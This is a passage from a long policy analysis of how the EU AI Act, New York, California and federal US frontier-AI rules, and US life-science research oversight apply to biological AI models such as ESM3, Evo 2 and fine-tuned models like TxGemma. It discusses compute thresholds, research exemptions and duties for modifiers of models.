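The large version is the most likely to fall under the Act. It can generate sequences, predict structures, work backwards from a structure to a sequence, label a protein's functions and improve a design over several rounds. It has nearly a hundred times the number of parameters set out in Recital 98. It also exceeds the compute threshold in paragraph 17, so that paragraph excludes it only because it does not generate language.

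Hayes describes an ESM3 input for keywords about a protein's function, and the model can also predict such keywords. The keywords come from written database entries, so Qureshi and colleagues are not quite right that ESM3 takes no human language as input at any stage. But attaching words from a fixed list to parts of a protein is very different from the communication and reasoning that paragraph 19 describes.

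If the Commission accepted the large version of ESM3 as general-purpose, it would still have to designate the model as posing systemic risk, because 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP is about a ninth of the threshold for presuming that risk. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 qualifies under Annex XIII because it handles biological sequences and its developers' paper presents it as a frontier model. In tests, the tuned large version beat RFdiffusion, a well-known specialist tool, by 66 per cent to 48 on the atomic design tasks, but it scored below AlphaFold 2, a model several years older, at predicting structures on all three of Hayes's test sets. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, which makes designation harder for a model from 2024.

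Even a successful designation would take time to have an effect. The Act covers foreign providers who supply a model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and Hopkins reports that the large version was available in the EU. But providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Biohub now presents the model on its *ESM3* page, with a hosted service and the code and weights on GitHub.

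### Could protein sequences count as language?

Hopkins, a health-security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, wants the Commission to clarify its guidelines to include biological models, and suggests two ways. One is to treat protein and DNA sequences as language. Paragraph 17 does not specify human language, and "natural language" appears only in examples. A protein model reads and writes strings in which the order of the letters determines what the protein does. EvolutionaryScale called *ESM3* a "frontier language model for biology" when it announced the model. The Commission also counts computer code as text even though people don't speak it, which supports this reading.

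Paragraph 19 of the guidelines is the main obstacle to treating protein models as general-purpose AI. The Commission singled out language because of what a model can do with it, and a protein model cannot use amino acids to explain a legal contract or plan a journey. Qureshi and colleagues want ESM3 regulated but conclude that "language" in the guidelines means human language. A developer's description of its own product carries little weight in interpreting the law. The wider use of "language" in biology refers to the training method, in which the same kind of network learns from letters whether they stand for words or amino acids.

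This approach would also cover an odd selection of models. It would include the large ESM3, which already had safety filtering, but not the open version. It would be more useful for Evo 2, which is open and well above the threshold, but it would still exclude most biological models because they are below the threshold.

### Is biology broad enough?

Hopkins's alternative relies on the exception in paragraph 20, which has no compute threshold. The Commission could treat a model as general if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks within biology. This would cover the large ESM3 and might also cover the open version and other smaller models. Hopkins argues that ESM3 resembles language models as the Commission describes them, because it communicates in protein sequences, stores biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function.

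The parallel is loose, but predicting a structure and designing a new sequence are different tasks, and scientists have often built separate tools for them. The Act also does not say that the tasks must come from different fields.

The Commission could answer that all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, just as all of a weather model's tasks concern the atmosphere. The guidelines give a weather model as an example of a narrow model, even though it may forecast rain, wind and temperature. If breadth within one field were enough to make a model general-purpose, the Commission would need to explain how large the field has to be, since even a chess program can play, analyse games and compose puzzles. Paragraph 20 is also meant for exceptional cases, so it is a poor basis for treating a whole class of models as general-purpose.

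Hopkins goes further and argues that even narrow biological models could qualify, because the output of one can become the input of another. A combination may well be more dangerous than its parts. But Article 3(63) lists the range of a model's own tasks and its usefulness to other systems as separate requirements. Almost any scientific program can feed its results into another, so Hopkins's reading would exclude hardly anything from the definition.

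The argument from generality within biology is the better of the two for a broadly capable model such as ESM3. It fits the Act's text and does not depend on a compute threshold that the Commission derived from language and image models. However, it requires someone to judge each model separately. Hopkins warns that this could produce uneven decisions and miss models that nobody brings to the Commission's attention, and therefore wants general criteria for biology. Hopkins expects these to place a limited burden on research, because only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties.

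### High-risk rules and later changes

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. It covers listed uses such as hiring and policing, and certain safety-related uses in regulated products such as medical devices. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* notes that these rules can also apply to a general-purpose model built into another system. The same is true of a specialist model. If a company built a protein model into diagnostic software, for example, the software might be high-risk, and the company would then have to show that it was safe and accurate enough for patients. Designing proteins is not a listed use, so the rules would seldom apply to a research tool or require an assessment of whether someone could misuse it.

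The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The package also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images. Neither change makes a biological model more likely to meet the definition of general-purpose AI.

The Commission does not appear to have changed its position either. In May 2026, the official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the original version. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* made nine recommendations for better biological risk assessments. The recommendations concern providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so they would improve those providers' duties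 without extending them to more kinds of model.

Qureshi and colleagues regard designating ESM3 as the easiest of their four proposed remedies in the short term. The Commission would have to read "generality" more broadly than its guidelines do, so they would prefer it to revise the guidelines too. It could do that without new legislation, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for generality within a specialised field.

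A third option is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take much longer, but it deals with the problem most directly. The Commission could then assess how dangerous a protein model is without first deciding whether proteins count as a language, or whether biology is a wide enough field for the model to be general-purpose.

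The last option is to use other EU laws. Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding biological models to the dual-use export list, though that would not address misuse inside the EU. They also suggest that the Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in 2025 to strengthen the biotechnology industry, could require risk assessments for biological tools. They say such initiatives are at an early stage and their effects are not yet known.

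## Research exemptions, and what research oversight catches instead

Even if the European Commission decided that broad biological models are general-purpose, the EU AI Act would not cover all of them, because it exempts scientific research. New York's law on frontier models exempts universities. The United States has rules for risky biology experiments, but they apply when a laboratory plans to make or alter an organism, so they do little to regulate the models themselves.

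### The two EU research exemptions

Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, exempts from the Act any AI system or model built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because the exemption depends on purpose, a drug company's in-house model could qualify as well as a university's.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the developer always meant to sell it. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.

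Both exemptions exist because, under Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. The same recital limits the first exemption to AI systems built solely for science, so a commercial chatbot stays under the Act even when a chemist uses it to plan experiments.

Both exemptions depend on two legal terms, which are set out in *Article 2 Scope*, Springlex's annotated copy of the article. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying an AI system to its first user, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. The second definition mentions only AI systems, so it is unclear when a developer puts a model on its own into service.

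### Lighter duties for open models

A general-purpose model outside the research exemptions may still face fewer requirements if it is open. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, its provider does not have to write the usual documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify.

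Providers of open-source models must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy because, as *Recital 104* of the EU AI Act explains, publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its data. Neither requirement concerns misuse. The open-source exemption from other requirements does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

Most biological AI models are probably not general-purpose, so their developers have no such duties to be exempt from. The Act only encourages developers of open tools of this kind to document them well, for example by publishing a description of the model and its data, according to DATUREX's *Recital 89*.

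### One model, from training to a company's product

Suppose a Dutch university trains a large protein model that the Commission accepts is general-purpose. The exemption in Article 2(8) applies while the university trains and tests the model, whatever it plans to do with the model later.

The university's biologists then start using the finished model to design enzymes. Their own use may count as putting it into service, in which case the Article 2(8) exemption no longer applies. The Article 2(6) exemption does apply, as long as they use the model only for research.

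The law is least clear when the university posts the weights online under an open licence. If the release is not a commercial activity, the university has not placed the model on the market and has no duties as a provider. It can also argue that it built the model solely for research, regardless of how others use it. But an open licence lets anyone use the model for anything, which is hard to reconcile with a sole purpose of research. If both arguments failed, the university would have to provide the data summary and the copyright policy. It would have to assess biological risks only if the model posed systemic risk.

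A company that downloads the weights and uses them in its own laboratory to look for new drugs is probably doing scientific research, so it is exempt too. If it builds the weights into software for sale, Article 2(8) stops applying to the software on the day it goes on the market. Article 2(6) also stops applying if the company sells the software for anything besides research, such as diagnosing patients. If the company sells it purely as a research tool, it could claim that Article 2(6) still applies, since the article does not exclude commercial suppliers. A sale can therefore end the exemptions, but publishing the weights may not, even though publication matters more for misuse.

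### Universities in New York and California

New York's exemption depends on the institution. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act's text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York universities share computing power.

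A university that sold a frontier model as a product would lose the exemption for that activity. The exemption does not cover independent research institutes or universities in other states. State universities may not need it, because the Act's duties apply to a "person", which it defines as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation.

An earlier draft also made the new owner responsible when a developer transferred all its rights in a model. The amended Act has no such clause and defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model. A start-up that acquired a university's frontier model and did no further training might therefore have few duties under the Act.

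California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, unlike New York's RAISE Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). It hardly needs one, because reaching the statute's threshold of 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) costs about $70 million in computing, more than a university laboratory is likely to spend on one model.

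The revenue test would protect universities much less, because many large research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would have to publish a safety framework like any large AI company. A smaller university that trained one would still have to publish a short report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents.

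New York uses the same compute threshold, and even Evo 2 is far below it, so the state's exemption doesn't affect current biological models either.

### What the 2024 research policy asked of modellers

American biologists who take federal money have long had to follow rules on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. In May 2024 the U.S. Government combined these rules with those on pathogens that researchers have made more likely to cause a pandemic. Under the combined policy, institutions had to identify such experiments, weigh the risks and benefits, and get approval from the funding agency before going ahead.

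These requirements did not cover computational work, but voluntary guidance encouraged institutions to oversee any computer-based research, however funded, that could produce a model "directly enabling" the design of an enhanced pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. It also encouraged them to consider whether the research should happen at all and, if so, how to share the results and data responsibly. The guidance came close to a capability test for biological models, since it applied to models of any size.

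Some institutions did adopt it. The Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research institute in Michigan, explained in its internal policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), how staff should identify purely computational projects of this kind, while acknowledging that the federal requirements did not cover them.

The federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It also suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous "gain-of-function" work, which makes a biological agent more harmful. In an accompanying fact sheet, *President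 Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House criticized the 2024 policy for relying on self-reporting.

### The 2026 replacement

The replacement came almost eleven months late, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the release date as 28 July 2026, though the document is dated 20 July. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to an independent review body. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift from using a limited list of pathogens to considering the possible consequences of the research. This suits AI-designed organisms better, because a new organism would not be on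 any list.

The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computational work. Purely computational research "is not prohibited", even if it develops new models or uses them to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The restriction on purely computational research therefore doesn't depend on what the model can do.

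The 2026 policy would not prohibit an experiment like Black and colleagues' retraining of Evo 2 on viral genomes, because they made no virus. The voluntary guidance that might have prompted a review in 2024 is gone.

Researchers at federally funded institutions must still check every life-science project against the policy's definitions, and "life sciences research" includes bioinformatics. But the policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research "with a biological agent", so someone who only trains a model can truthfully declare that the project does not qualify. The review body may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year. An audit would confirm that the project involved no organism, but it would not examine the model.

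Under the new federal policy on high-risk life sciences, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to "monitor advancements", but the group will have no power under the policy to inspect a model or delay its release. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstated the policy when it reported that a new oversight body would review AI's use and development in biology.

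Much of the system is unfinished. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding have until 16 January 2027 to set up review committees, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies issue guidance and the new reviews are in place. Colorado State University's *Institutional Review Entity (IRE)* tells staff that all the university's life-science research will need review, and that the university is still preparing the training and procedures.

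A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, although ignoring the advice may cost it federal funding later. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, had similarly warned that platforms combining AI models, scientific data and automated laboratories might escape federal oversight altogether if companies and universities build them outside federal systems.

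### When nobody chose the genetic change

A different set of rules, the NIH Guidelines, governs safety in genetic engineering laboratories. Pannu told Congress that the guidelines assume a researcher has deliberately chosen each genetic change. A safety committee can then look up how dangerous the starting organism is, ask what the change should do, and decide what containment the experiment needs.

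A generative model disrupts the second step. It may propose a whole genome that draws on anything in its training data, and the scientist who asked for it may not know why it contains a particular change. A committee reviewing the AI-designed bacteriophages could at least reason from their natural template, ΦX174, but it would have much less information about a design with no close natural relative. Pannu wants NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert must review an AI-generated design and how that expert should choose the precautions. NIH was already revising its biosafety rules when Pannu testified in December 2025, and Pannu asked Congress to ensure the revision covered AI.

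The 2026 policy has a similar weakness. It treats research as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". This standard works for a familiar change to a familiar virus, but experts may have little basis for predicting what a design unlike anything they have studied would do.

Fixing this would make laboratories safer and might stop a team from accidentally making something dangerous. It would not affect the release of a model, or anyone who downloaded it and worked outside research oversight.

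### Should research be exempt?

Scientists often cannot know what a model will do until they have built it, so requiring permission first would restrict inquiry itself. The average risk from these models is also low. Pannu thinks only a narrow set of advanced biological models currently warrants such a requirement.

Universities may also struggle to comply, since few laboratories have staff for regulatory work. When the government was planning its 2024 policy, MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies, warned that widening its scope would mean educating many more researchers, finding more expert reviewers and handling a larger workload. It also feared that vague definitions would lead to uneven enforcement. The policy covered only laboratory work, and including AI models would have added to the work of complying.

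The main argument against research exemptions is that they cover many of the institutions that build biological models. Researchers at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, and a non-profit institute built Evo 2. But companies built AlphaFold 2, ESM3 and ESM-2. Academic developers are clearly important, but figures on the share of biological models that comes from universities are lacking, so the common claim that academics build most of them is based more on examples than on a count.

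Self-regulation has not made up for the lack of rules. In 2024 developers of biological AI models from several countries signed a voluntary statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign, that included commitments to evaluate safety and reduce risks. But Epoch AI's 2026 survey found that very few developers had assessed a model's risks before release. Pannu told Congress that releasing models without basic safety checks would be unacceptable in other areas of life science.

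The case for exempting research is strongest while a model stays inside the laboratory that built it, and much weaker once anyone can download it. A law could keep the exemption for training and internal use, and require a check before release only for models with defined dangerous capabilities. Nothing would change for most academic developers. In the United States, the review committees due in January 2027 could check these models, much as the Van Andel Institute arranged for its own computational projects. They would need new members because the 2026 policy requires expertise in the life sciences but not in AI.

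## Specialists made by fine-tuning general open models, 2025 to 2026

A laboratory can make a specialist model by downloading a general language model with open weights and training it further on scientific data. The original model is often general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, so its developer has duties whatever others do with the model. Unlike with protein models, the legal question is whether the laboratory that modifies the model also takes on duties. Under the European Commission's current guidelines, it almost never does.

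### How a general model becomes a specialist

Developers can specialise a model in three ways, which they often combine. In continued training, the model keeps predicting the next token, as in its original training, but on material from one field. In instruction tuning, developers train it on many examples of requests with good answers, so that it learns to handle the questions scientists ask. They can also connect it to tools, such as databases or other models, that it uses while working on an answer. This leaves the weights unchanged and uses no training compute.

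Language models take text as input, so developers must first convert their data to text. Proteins and small molecules already have standard written notations, but cells do not. Cell2Sentence converts measurements of gene activity in a single cell into a "sentence" that lists the genes' names from most to least active. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) explains that a simple statistical formula turns a gene's place in the list back into an approximate level of activity, so the conversion loses little information. A model trained on these sentences can identify a cell's type or write a realistic sentence for a type the user names.

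The first Cell2Sentence model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, according to the survey *Transformer-based Single-Cell Language Model* (2024). A later model has 410 million parameters and was trained on the 200 most active genes from each of more than 57 million human and mouse cells. The largest, C2S-Scale, has 27 billion parameters and was built from Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight language models. Google and Yale University announced it in October 2025 and said it was trained on more than a billion tokens of cell measurements, biological text and labels. It predicted that an existing experimental drug would make tumour cells easier for the immune system to recognise. Laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction, though this early result is a long way from a treatment.

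*Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) finds that C2S-Scale competes with models designed for single-cell data much better than other text-based approaches do. It also criticizes the training for having several stages, needing large curated datasets and being computationally demanding. The amount of computation is large for a biology laboratory but tiny by the standards of AI law.

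### TxGemma, a general model tuned for drug development

TxGemma also started from Gemma 2, and its developers published much more about its training. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025), in *TxGemma*, made about 7 million training examples from 66 public datasets on small molecules, proteins, DNA and RNA, diseases and cell lines. Each example has an instruction, a few sentences of background, a question and the correct answer. One question is whether a given molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The models went through the examples 12 times, or 67 billion tokens in all.

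The largest version of TxGemma, which Google released with open weights, has 27 billion parameters. It beat the best specialist models on 26 of 66 drug-development tasks, and on 50 it either beat them or came within about 10 per cent. It did clearly worse on the other 16. A single language model with fairly little extra training could therefore compete with dozens of tools each designed for one job. Its tasks include predicting toxicity, which is routine in drug development and is also the ability that Urbina and Ekins redirected in their 2022 experiment.

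Specialisation lowered Gemma 2's score on a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects from 75 per cent to 54 per cent. Wang and colleagues also made a conversational version, trained on 70 per cent general examples and 30 per cent therapeutic ones. It scored 74 per cent on the same test, but its median performance on the drug-development tasks was about 11 per cent lower than the specialised version's.

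They then gave TxGemma, web search, chemical databases and other tools to an agent running on Gemini 2.5, Google's much larger closed model. The agent correctly answered 20.1 per cent of a set of very hard chemistry and biology questions, compared with 17.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. With the same tools, an agent running on the older Gemini 1.5 scored 11.9 per cent. The tools helped in both cases, but the choice of general model made a bigger difference.

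### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that someone may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, points out that the Act does not specify when that person becomes responsible. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who changes another provider's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

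The Commission chose a share because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed number of operations would have treated large and small models differently.

Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

A third of that is about 7 × 10^23. Fine-tuning the whole model on 1 billion tokens takes

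C ≈ 6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is about 4,300 times too little to make the modifier a provider. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out, and the comparison comes down to tokens. The modifier would need a third of 13 trillion, or about 4.3 trillion.

| Further training of Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original |
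|---|---|---|---|
| A billion tokens of domain data | 1 billion | 1.6 × 10^20 | 0.008% |
| TxGemma | 67 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
| Every known protein sequence, once | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 11% |
| The one-third line | 4.3 trillion | 7.0 × 10^23 | 33% |

A billion tokens may be too low for C2S-Scale. The 57 million cells used to train the smaller model, with 200 genes each, give 11.4 billion gene names, and many names take more than one token. At three tokens per name, a single pass through this data with the 27-billion-parameter model would use about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still only about 1/130 of the threshold.

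If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. The second figure is about 21 times lower than the threshold for modifying Gemma 2, so a modifier who lacks the information may face a much stricter test. Even so, tuning on the scale of TxGemma would use only a third of the compute needed to reach that lower figure.

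### What a modifier would have to do

A modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the newly added data. But if the original model already carries systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk, because the Commission believes the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

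The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and describes it as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, it tells developers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission could decide that a much smaller change had significantly altered a model's capabilities, though the FAQ gives developers little reason to expect that.

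The rule would not apply to TxGemma, because Google made both TxGemma and the model it was fine-tuned from. The Commission treats any later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The rule also would not apply to someone who retrained ESM-2 or another biological model on viral proteins, since it covers only changes to general-purpose models.

Fine-tuning might make a model too narrow to count as general-purpose, which Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), mention as one way to avoid the duties altogether. They argue for a strict reading of "narrow" and criticise a consultation draft that gave a coding model as an example of a narrow model. They consider a model that can write any kind of code general, because software runs hospitals, banks and weapons. The final guidelines omit the example. TxGemma's specialised version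 is harder to classify, because it lost much of its general knowledge but can still perform 66 tasks across drug development.

### California adds the stages together

California's SB 53, by contrast, counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning or other modification toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. TxGemma's total is about 2.12 × 10^24 operations, or about 2% of the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from Gemma 2. Adding the stages together matters only when the starting model is already near or above the threshold.

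Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the company is a frontier developer. If a second company does the fine-tuning, responsibility is less clear. The first company stopped below the threshold. The second could argue that it performed only 2 × 10^25 operations itself, and that the duties fall on whoever trained a frontier model. If a court accepted this, neither company would have duties for a model above the threshold.

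The EU has a similar gap at 10^25 FLOP. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's draft would have made a modifier responsible when the combined compute first crossed that level. They approved of this provision because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing up the training. The final guidelines have no equivalent for modifiers. A company could add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, which would bring the total above 10^25 while keeping the added compute below one third of the original.

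An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for fine-tuned models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold set by a new state office. The bill's definition of "post-training modification" also included giving a model tools or removing its safeguards, which may take hardly any compute.

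### Should duties depend on the change in capability?

Compute is a particularly poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025; published in the European Journal of Risk Regulation in 2026) cites a 2023 study of techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. On those figures, a modifier could make a model much more capable while using far less than one third of the compute originally used to train it.

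One response is to regulate modifiers directly, according to their capabilities and risks. Williams and colleagues sketch a scheme in which duties would apply only if the original model was regulated and the modifier had either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk had become unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer or a large gain in ability on tasks in a high-risk field. The modifier would then register with a regulator and show either that the risk was acceptable or that precautions had made it so.

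Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short, structured check of what might go wrong. Anyone who modified a model would become a provider by crossing the threshold or failing the check. Fine-tuning on ordinary factory data would normally pass the check, but fine-tuning on even a small amount of data that increased biological or chemical risks would fail. They would also align the rules with EU product liability law, so that someone who substantially modifies a model could be liable for defects as its manufacturer.

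The main objection to both proposals is the number of people they might affect. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands, from individuals to multinationals, and note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Even a brief check would be a burden for a student, and someone who modifies a model without knowing much about how it was trained may not be able to judge the risk. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for small firms. The first condition in Williams and colleagues' sketch would also limit the number of developers affected, but it would not cover specialists made from ESM-2 or any other unregulated model.

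Another response is to put the duties on the original developer, who usually has more money and expertise. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards or restore knowledge that its developer withheld, so regulators could require the developer to test fine-tuned versions before release. The developer of a closed model could also check customers' identities and restrict what they change, but these controls are largely impractical for open models like Gemma. Strict duties might also lead developers to forbid useful modifications.

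Governments could instead issue voluntary guidance and rely on ordinary liability law. This would spare small developers but might have little effect on careless or malicious ones. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance as a minimum and expect duties on original developers to be necessary. They would add duties for modifiers only if monitoring showed that the other measures had not worked, partly because there are surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models.

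Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for most modified models, but less reasonable for an open biological specialist, because nobody can recall it once it is released. A capability test would suit that case better than a threshold based on share of compute. Wang and colleagues have already compared Gemma 2 with its tuned versions on the same drug-development tasks, and a regulator could ask for a similar comparison on a short list of dangerous capabilities. The tests would still have to be safe to run and cheap enough for a small laboratory.

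## September 2025 to December 2026: US frontier laws and the 10^26 line

American frontier AI laws do not use a capability test of that kind to decide which models they cover. California, New York and Illinois now have these laws, and the leading federal bill would largely replace them. The California and New York laws and the federal bill cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By December 2026 even Anthropic, which had supported that threshold in California, was arguing that it was too high. A lower threshold would still cover few biological AI models, because they are not general-purpose.

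### California and the states that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Its 10^26 threshold applies as soon as a developer begins training a foundation model of that size. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. The revenue total includes affiliated companies, as the National Law Review notes, so a developer cannot avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

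A company counts as a frontier developer if its largest training run exceeds the threshold, but it must provide transparency reports only for the models above that threshold. A company fully subject to the law can therefore release a smaller model, general or specialist, without a transparency report.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same compute threshold and $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes both states' laws as similar frameworks inspired by California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 53 and RAISE place duties only on model developers. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward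 a Federal Framework*.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Newsom's request, advised against relying on model size. It came out in June, three months before he signed the law. In the words of *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, fixed thresholds are "both too narrow and too broad". The experts preferred to consider what a model can do, how much access people have to it, where they use it and how it behaves when testers try to make it misbehave. Under that approach, a protein model's small size would not have exempted it. A small model that helps design malware would attract scrutiny, while a large one that only analyses business data might not.

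The Legislature moved in the other direction. Amendments listed by the California State Assembly excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, and the amendments replaced that power with a yearly report to the Legislature.

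In its findings, *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. It does not anticipate that a specialist model could also be dangerous.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is H.R. 9925, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It defines a foundation model much as SB 53 does, as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

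The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three tiers of duties, each adding to the one below it.

| Developer | Size test over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Transparency reports on new models; reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
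| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

Counting money spent as well as money earned makes sense for AI companies, some of which spend billions before they have many customers. The test still excludes nearly every biology laboratory from the upper tiers. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, $1 billion would pay for more than 600 training runs the size of Evo 2's.

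The open DNA model Evo 2 is a good test of the definition because it can do several different things. Its training data might count as broad because they include DNA from every domain of life, though a court could also decide that nine trillion letters of one kind of data are large in quantity but not broad. Its adaptability is also arguable, since other scientists can tune it for new tasks, but all its tasks are in genetics. It most clearly fails on generality of output, because it produces only DNA sequences and scores for them. The bill requires all three features, so failing this one is enough to exclude Evo 2.

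Evo 2 also falls short of the 10^26 threshold by a factor of about 46. If Congress lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations to fix this, the bill would cover Gemma 2, the general language model behind TxGemma, but still not Evo 2, even though both took almost exactly the same amount of compute, a little over 2 × 10^24 operations. A threshold of 10^23 would cover many small chatbots, some from university departments, before it covered a single protein model.

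The bill would probably cover a specialist cybersecurity model fine-tuned from a general model already above the threshold, unless its developer had made it too narrow to count as a foundation model.

### What the agency could change

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

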